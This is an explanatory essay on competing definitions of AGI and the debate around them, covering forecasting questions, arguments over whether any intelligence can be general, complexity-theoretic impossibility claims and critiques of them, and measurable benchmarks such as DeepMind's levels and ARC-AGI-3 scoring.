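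Two people can disagree in this way because they mean different things by AGI, or because they judge the same system differently. To find out which, one could ask both a concrete question, such as whether the system could keep a company's accounts for a year without help. If they agree on the answer but still disagree about AGI, they are disagreeing about the word. Toner's essay doesn't include such a test of the people it mentions, but the definitions it lists make a disagreement about the word very likely. In that list, Google DeepMind's definition requires matching humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the definition from Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, requires "all" human cognitive capabilities.

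Her favourite entry is a joke by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defined AGI as, among other things, "the thing everyone else is talking about". There is some truth in the joke, since people often use a technical word they can't define and rely on somebody else who can. Most of us talk about inflation this way, relying on statisticians who publish their method. But the experts we would rely on to define "AGI" give different answers.

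Toner would rather people named the specific milestone they expect, such as AI that does all the work of AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply it with energy and chips. She would accept "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than today's. She concedes that this term is also vague, and that it is useful only because current systems are still far from what it describes. By her reasoning, it should stop being useful as systems get closer.

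She wants clearer language because she thinks people have to prepare for a world with extremely advanced AI, and she worries that the term "AGI" is getting in the way. Someone could accept her whole argument against the term and still expect machines to take over most human work within a few years.

### Two questions on one website

Much can depend on how AGI is defined. For example, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one, each with its own list of tests.

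The weaker version is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which a user of that name opened in January 2020. In an early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question was simply about AGI, and the word "weakly" was nowhere in the title. The text admits that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define" and then sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

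- The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden machine and a hidden person and try to tell which is which.
- It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles where common sense determines what a pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
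- It must learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four, so a developer can't combine separate programs that each do only one. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by vote.

A prediction market's copy of the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses tests that "at least some humans" can complete, so they can be much harder. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions and identify the machine. The system must also assemble a model car with a robot, answer questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

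The table gives each question's median date at two points a year apart. The 2025 dates come from the page for Anthony's question, and the 2026 dates come from Metaculus's list of questions.

| When | "Weakly general" AI | First "general" AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

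In October 2026, a headline writer could have reported that Metaculus expected general AI in 2027 or in 2030, and cited a real question for either date. The two groups of forecasters are not identical, but they use the same website at the same time, so most of the gap presumably comes from the difference between the tests. The gap shrank by two and a half years in twelve months, almost entirely because forecasters moved the date for the harder test earlier.

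Even with a fixed definition, the date remains uncertain. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the harder question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That range is well over twice as long as the gap between the two medians, so the choice of definition still matters less to the forecast than uncertainty about the future.

Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to the forecast date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first "general" system. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it's odd that the forecasts put superintelligence before general intelligence. The model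 car requirement may be part of the reason, since software could become superhuman at mental work while robots remained clumsy.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus's harder question as both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind, so the car-assembly test could delay the AGI date until long after AI can do remote office work or help with research. Yet the tests don't cover carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus has made its claims about AGI checkable, as critics demand, but its tests may not measure what its readers wanted to know.

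### A stricter definition and a different panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more strictly. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but couldn't do simultaneous interpreting would not qualify.

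The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI in this sense exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

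People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying it by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only at some point between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, because it combines medians that may come from different people.)

Even with the condition, 2050 is about twenty years later than Metaculus's latest date for a "general" system. The gap may reflect differences between the panels as well as the stricter definition. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's own definition gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, so groups using the same definition can give dates decades apart. That comparison is also imperfect, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates. The figures don't show how much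 of the twenty-year gap comes from the wording.

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 suggests that wording can change forecasts even when the meaning stays much the same. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do any human task by 2047, but the same chance that it would be able to do any human occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the task definition is the stricter one, and it got the earlier date. A stricter meaning therefore can't explain the 69-year gap. The critics are right that wording matters, but even a perfect definition of AGI would not prevent this effect.

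The Forecasting Research Institute does not keep to one definition either. A footnote in its article describes the AGI date as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best humans are a higher standard than the 90th percentile, "the vast majority" of tasks may be a lower one than every occupation, and there is no longer a limit on cost. It is not surprising that chief executives change definitions between interviews when people who write forecasting questions for a living do so within a single article.

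### Vague, ambiguous or empty

The usual reply is that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. Toner makes this point, citing love, life and justice as examples. Biologists disagree about whether a virus is alive, but they agree that a dog is and a stone isn't. Doctors can treat pneumonia without an exact boundary between health and illness.

AGI has clear cases, although the positive ones are still hypothetical. A pocket calculator isn't AGI on anyone's definition. A machine that learned any job, physical or mental, as quickly as the best human, and then did it better and more cheaply for years without supervision, would satisfy nearly every definition. Pennachin and Goertzel might still reject it, because they wanted software with its own feelings. Since the concept separates these cases, it has some content, and the charge that it is meaningless goes too far. But the systems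 people argue about fall between these cases.

The comparison with life addresses only part of this problem, because "AGI" is both vague and ambiguous. A word is vague if it has one meaning with unclear boundaries, like "tall", and ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, like "bank", which can be a business or the side of a river. Making one meaning more precise doesn't remove the ambiguity. OpenAI could make its charter less vague by specifying that "most" economically valuable work means 70% of it, but it would still mean something different by "AGI" than François Chollet, who cares about how efficiently a system learns.

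Ambiguity is the easier of the two problems to fix, since speakers only have to say which meaning they intend. Toner's complaint is largely about ambiguity. Khlaaf's would still apply if everyone agreed to define AGI by "most cognitive tasks", because that phrase is vague.

A defender of the term could go further and compare pursuing AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A family leaving Chicago has no reason to discuss whether Santa Cruz counts as part of it, but they might as they get close. On this view, today's arguments about the meaning of AGI are a normal part of getting near it and shouldn't embarrass anyone who has pursued it. Toner's cloud is a similar comparison, although she takes it as a reason to retire the word.

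The comparison with the drive explains why people argue so much more about the definition of AGI now than they did twenty years ago, when the disagreement did little harm. But the increase isn't evidence that AGI is near, because people also argue more about a word when more of them use it or when money depends on it. AI could also get stuck just short of some definition for years, as a car can sit in traffic for hours a mile from the county line.

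The comparison also assumes that all the disputed destinations lie in the same direction, as they do from Chicago, so every hour of driving brings the family closer to all of them. Jagged progress in AI may not bring a system closer to every definition of AGI at once. A company that trains a system on one office job after another could get steadily closer to OpenAI's definition but hardly any closer to Chollet's.

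The family may eventually need an answer, for instance if their insurance covers them only inside the Bay Area. They can then look up which counties the insurer includes. The comparison makes it reasonable to have started work without a similar list of criteria for AGI, but it doesn't supply one. OpenAI will need one to keep its charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to AGI. Several groups of researchers have since proposed tests that could serve as the list. Others, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to the word "general" itself.

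## Whether any intelligence can be general, and whether machine learning can reach it

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence. On a podcast in late 2025, he said the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called our sense of being general an illusion. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, also quotes Demis Hassabis, who called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, posted "Demis is right".

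LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about present systems. Fortune (2026) reported that in separate remarks at Davos in January 2026, both doubted that today's large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. LeCun does think machines can surpass the human level, and he wants them to go well beyond it, but he objects to calling either such machines or humans general.

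### Whether people are general

LeCun made the argument at length with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say people call human intelligence general for two reasons. The first is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as plan, walk, handle objects and think abstractly. The second is that people can specialise in whatever they like, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both reasons circular, since each defines generality by what humans can do and then offers humans as the perfect example of it.

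An ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or write a symphony like Beethoven. Goldfeder and colleagues think we overlook such gaps because the skills that come most easily to us are the ones our ancestors needed to survive. Walking across a crowded room feels easier than playing chess but is much harder to program, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox.

Specialising doesn't remove the gaps either, they argue, and their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. He shows how far a human mind can adapt to chess, yet the best programs easily beat him, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that does. Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by comparison with other people, and people in general are bad at it. LeCun gave the reason on the podcast: strong chess requires a search through a huge tree of moves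 and replies, and we don't have the memory for it. The paper adds that many animals do things we can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes. (Some blind people do learn a version of this by clicking their tongues.)

The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible players, which few defenders of AGI would deny, but it is weak evidence of how many kinds of task people can learn. Carlsen learned chess with the same brain he used to learn to speak, read and tie his shoelaces, while the program that beats him can learn none of these. Hassabis made a similar point when he found it amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

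LeCun and his co-authors could answer that this is a list of human achievements drawn up by a human. A task that no person could even begin to learn would never appear on it. That reply is fair, but it does little to undermine AGI as most people define it. Google's definition requires only that AI match people at most cognitive tasks, and a machine could do that whether or not "general" is the right word for human intelligence.

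Hassabis's main argument is that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in principle they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. Universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, is a different idea.

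Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither. They think it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and say it would make little difference if brains were. They argue that finite memory, time and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver" of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

The critics are right that Hassabis's standard doesn't settle much. A 1980s home computer was also approximately a Turing machine, since it could run any program that fitted in its memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Learning also requires finding the right program from examples, which a machine that can run any program may not be able to do. But the "tiny sliver" objection is weaker than it sounds, because it counts every possible function as a problem, including an enormous number of random ones that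 nobody would want to solve.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

That way of counting also underlies the No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to argue that true generality cannot be achieved. Citing a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready, they take the theorem to mean that no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best for every problem. The 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* lists separate versions of the theorem for learning from labelled examples and for optimisation, the search for the best option.

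In an imaginary world with only three yes-or-no questions, A, B and C, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to answer all three, and each of these is a function. A learner sees the answers to A and B and has to predict the answer to C.

The answers the learner has seen always fit exactly two of the eight functions, one with yes for C and one with no. If all eight functions are equally likely, every method of predicting the answer for C is right half the time on average, no better than a coin toss.

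Now suppose the world has some structure, so that the two constant functions (all yes and all no) each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have probability 1/12. The table shows a learner that always predicts the same answer for C as for B.

| Answers to A, B and C | Prediction for C | Combined probability if all eight are equally likely | Combined probability in the structured world |
|---|---|---|---|
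| yes-yes-yes or no-no-no | Right | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| yes-yes-no or no-no-yes | Wrong | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| yes-no-no or no-yes-yes | Right | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| yes-no-yes or no-yes-no | Wrong | 1/4 | 1/6 |

This learner is right half the time in the first world and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of the time in the second. No learner can beat 2/3 there, because copying the answer is right three times in four when A and B agree, and C is equally likely to be yes or no when they disagree. A learner that always predicts that C will differ from B also scores 1/2 in the first world, but only 1/3 in the second, structured world.

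Machine learning researchers call this kind of habit an inductive bias, meaning that a learner prefers some answers over others that fit the data equally well. Under the no free lunch theorem, whatever a bias gains on some functions it loses on others, as long as every function counts equally. In our world they don't count equally, because there are regularities. Stones that fell yesterday fall today, and a photograph of a cat looks nothing like random dots. The theorem rules out success across all possible problems when they are equally likely, but it doesn't rule out a learner that does well at a very wide range of problems that share our world's regularities.

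Hassabis accepts that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from, so much of his disagreement with LeCun is about how broad a specialisation must be to count as general. LeCun's own idea of intelligence is close to what many people mean by general intelligence. The Decoder later reported his view that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and Chollet's definition of AGI is also based on handling new problems.

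Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing for each. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who has learned to add can add any two numbers without a separate lesson for each sum. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can also hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

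Goldfeder and colleagues' best evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained for the single problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts and sends each job to the right one. That exception gives a defender of AGI most of what they want, because a machine that did both jobs well would be more general than AlphaFold, however it worked inside. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the human brain, too, as "a system of systems".

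### Universal intelligence as a formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, had already separated general from universal intelligence when he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a definition of the latter in 2007. They considered human intelligence far too limited to serve as the standard. In words, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

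Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
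- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π), with the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which is the agent's universal intelligence.

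Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so they avoid the assumption on which No Free Lunch depends. An agent that exploits simple regularities, as the learner does when it expects C to match B, can score better than one that ignores them.

But nobody can calculate Υ, mainly because nobody can calculate K. If a program could find K for any string of bits, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a K above a million. If both programs together took up less than a million bits, they would be a description of that string shorter than the shortest possible one, which is a contradiction. (If they are longer, a big enough number in place of the million leads to the same contradiction.) *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* reaches the same result through the halting problem. A program that computed K exactly could also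 decide whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

A tester can still get an upper limit on K, for instance by measuring the length of a compressed description of the environment. However, there are infinitely many environments, and K depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, which a person has to choose. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the measure could not become an effective test until various practical problems were solved.

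### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition of AGI has to meet three criteria. It must be feasible, meaning that someone could reach the goal at least in theory. It must be consistent, meaning that if it is presented as general, it really is. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

They find that every well-known definition fails at least one of them. Their table lists the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, once correctly and once misattributed to *Levels of AGI*, with a different verdict each time. They note that a definition can fail in several ways, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other. The version below credits the wording only to OpenAI.

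| Source | What the definition requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent and not assessable | It covers only some tasks, and the list of tasks to test keeps growing |
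| Hassabis | Doing nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Inconsistent | It centres on humans and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet | Acquiring new skills efficiently | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
| *Levels of AGI* | Doing a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow it |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals across all computable environments | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow it |

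If "general" means "covering everything", no definition of AGI can pass both the feasibility test and the consistency test. A definition that covers every possible task fails on feasibility, and one that covers fewer fails on consistency because it still uses the word "general". Goertzel instead treated generality as a matter of degree, and on his reading four of the six definitions in the table pass the consistency test.

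Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is mere semantics. They reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is setting its goal, because believing that human intelligence is general has led people to aim at imitating humans when machines could do more. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, such as the "superhuman adaptable intelligence" they propose, but it doesn't make the existing definitions incoherent, since people can know exactly what would count as reaching a goal even if it is badly named.

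The verdict on *Levels of AGI* looks wrong on any reading. People already do a wide range of tasks at human level with finite resources. "Matching or exceeding" that level doesn't require a machine to be far above it at everything at once, which may be impossible. Legg and Hutter's definition is also an odd one to call infeasible, because it provides a scale with no pass mark. An agent can score low on it, as every real agent presumably does. The better objection is that nobody can compute the score, and the paper's text does use Legg and Hutter's own admission of this to illustrate the problem of assessment.

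The complaint that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter can't be assessed is stronger, since new kinds of work keep appearing. It would be decisive if a tester had to check every task, but a tester could sample jobs, just as statisticians measure inflation from a sample of prices. The charter would still have to specify which jobs to sample from.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

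The Dutch cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues say they have proved that creating a human-like mind by learning from data would take an impossible amount of time and data (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't deny that a machine could have such a mind in principle.

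They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI under very favourable conditions. Her data are free of errors, and she can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she has time for. She can use any machine learning method, existing or future. She knows that a suitable program exists and will fit in her computer's memory.

Each of her samples is a pair, a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A that meets this condition:

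Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a randomly drawn situation that takes n bits to describe, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. The fraction |B_s| ÷ |B| is the chance that a randomly picked behaviour is human-like. If people might do 10 out of 1,000 possible things, that chance is 1%. The margin by which the program has to exceed it is ε(n).

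The margin can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations become more complex, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to be right only 1.01% of the time. Her method needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

According to the Ingenia Theorem, this problem is intractable, or more exactly, NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A method whose steps double with every extra bit is not fast, and would take about a thousand steps for 10 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100.

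The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver can draw random strings of bits, each with the label yes or no, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program labels every string correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but telling them apart is intractable all the same. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

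1. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that solved her problem.
2. Give it the labelled strings from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle as its data. The strings take the place of situations, and the labels take the place of behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat the whole process several times, and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

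This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Ingenia's fast method therefore can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it properly. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could quickly make and assemble the parts, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

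Even if all of this were right, it would apply to only some kinds of AGI. The theorem concerns behaviour that a human might display. An accounting program that never made a mistake, or a chess program that played moves no person would consider, might fail by that standard and still outperform people at paid work. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if the two were the same, but OpenAI's charter requires only something like human-level performance.

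### Guerzhoy's objection

The more serious problem is in step 2, where the labelled strings replace human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia wanted a method that works on data from people. Such a method might fail completely on the strings in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, but that would prove nothing about how it does on data from people. The proof uses the same letter for the distribution of human behaviour and for any distribution that a fast program can sample from, which makes the change hard to notice.

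To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data coming from human behaviour, so the argument would also prove that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. A defender could reply that the photographs have a limited size, while the theorem is about what happens as inputs grow. That objection doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's simpler example, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is easy to learn at any size.

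He grants that the proof can work if Ingenia's method has to succeed whatever the data are, as the paper's appendix states. But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and still too hard to learn. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are hard, without checking whether it belongs to an easy special class. He also rejects the claim that Ingenia's advantages make the theorem a minimum estimate of the real difficulty, because van Rooij and colleagues made her job easier in several ways but also required her method to cope with data that no human would produce.

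One defence of the theorem is that it covers only data that a fast program can generate. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. But the restriction doesn't exclude the troublesome cases, because a fast program can produce the output of a cryptographic function, which people design so that nobody can work backwards from that output. Human behaviour is far more orderly. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language.

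Language models give another reason to doubt that human behaviour is among the worst cases. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem, but a language model continues a sentence as a person might far more often than random picking would. Suppose only one human situation in a hundred involved a written question, and a model gave a human-like answer to half of those and guessed everywhere else. It would beat chance by nearly half a percentage point, far more than the 0.01 points in the example above. This suggests that the human data available so far are much easier to learn from than the data in Perfect-vs-Chance, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows without limit.

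Guerzhoy thinks that anyone trying to repair the proof would first need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They might try to show that some part of human behaviour is as hard to predict as a secret code, since people can follow complicated procedures, including ones for encrypting messages. But people have small working memories and usually do such things with pen and paper. If the training data include what they write down along the way, learning the procedure may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but we would learn nothing interesting about the mind from that. People may also mostly follow procedures for which somebody has already written code, and a learner could find that code in its training data.

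A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Image recognition improved greatly, partly because researchers used convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. Some other design might suit human behaviour equally well, and a learner with that design could succeed where a blind search would fail. This isn't an error in the original proof, and Guerzhoy doesn't present it as one.

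*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, an earlier paper about the simple rules of thumb that people use to make decisions, contains a possible answer for van Rooij's side. In a world where famous competitors usually win, guessing that the famous one will win is an excellent rule. But even when a good rule exists, evolution or any other process of adaptation may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. The same may be true of engineers looking for the right bias for AGI.

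Human children show that such a bias exists, since they learn to behave like people within a few years and from far less text than a language model reads. How hard it is to find remains an open question, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brains children start with. Engineers may be quicker, as they can copy what works and test ideas deliberately, or they may never find it. Guerzhoy accepts that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and claims only that nobody has proved it mathematically impossible to find a suitable bias.

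Van Rooij and Guest stand by their conclusion in later writing and add a point that doesn't depend on the theorem. According to Radboud University, where both work, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood what caused the tides. A model that predicts what people do may likewise explain nothing about how they think. This is a good warning for psychologists who want to use language models as theories of the mind, but it leaves open how much of people's work such a model could do.

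## Definitions of AGI built to be measured

The most direct reply to people who call AGI too vague to check is a definition with a test. Legg and Hutter's formula can't serve as a test because nobody can compute it. But Google DeepMind has proposed a grid of levels and, later, a list of mental faculties. François Chollet has built a series of puzzle tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues have devised a score from 0% to 100%.

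A test can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written driving test, for example, is a good measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor measure of whether they can park. Construct validity is harder to establish for tests of AGI because people disagree about what AGI is.

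### Levels and faculties at Google DeepMind

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaces the question of whether a system is AGI with the question of how far it has come. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* notes, the idea resembles the standard levels for self-driving cars. Morris and her colleagues rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, gives the upper levels for general systems:

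- A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.
- An Expert system reaches the 90th percentile.
- A Virtuoso system reaches the 99th percentile.
- A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but as a narrow system. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

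The grid allows a more useful answer than yes or no, but a rating requires a list of tasks, and the 2023 paper doesn't fix one. Suppose a tester picks 100 tasks, and a system rates as Competent because it matches the median skilled adult on 55 of them. If the tester replaces ten of those 55 with tasks the system can't do, the same system loses the rating.

The grid also has several steps for performance but only two for breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Finer steps suit LLMs better, but they make the missing list matter more.

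Morris and Shane Legg, who worked on the levels, also worked on DeepMind's 2026 proposal. In it, Burnell and colleagues write that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

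A tester would give a system and a sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, with many tasks for each faculty, and work out what percentage of the adults the system outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party should check the results. The system gets a percentile for each of the ten faculties instead of a single score, so poor attention shows up even if its memory is excellent.

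A machine could fail this standard and still be more of an all-rounder than most people. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. But half of all people are below the median in any given faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it can't be more than half.

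So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems because the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps, and many of the good tests are public. They also grant that researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

Chollet's approach has produced far more results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Each puzzle in his first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help.

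Language models did badly on the test until late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to solve it. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The foundation believes that developers have since undermined both versions, perhaps unintentionally, through the way they train models. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and solve them, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports evidence of this from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation didn't tell it the name of the test or which colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still used the right colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so it had probably met a lot of ARC puzzles in training. If so, a high score is weak evidence of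 quick learning, because most of the practice took place before the test.

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers also checked the games for similarity, and judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition.

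The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. For each level, the baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished it, and *a* is the number of actions the system took. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a visual way for models to play, sets out the formula in the official scoring program:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Because of the square, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% rather than 50%. The foundation wanted to penalise blind searching because the two best entries in a 2025 trial competition had explored as many actions as possible in the hope of stumbling on a win. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much.

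The table shows how an imaginary system would do in a game with five levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

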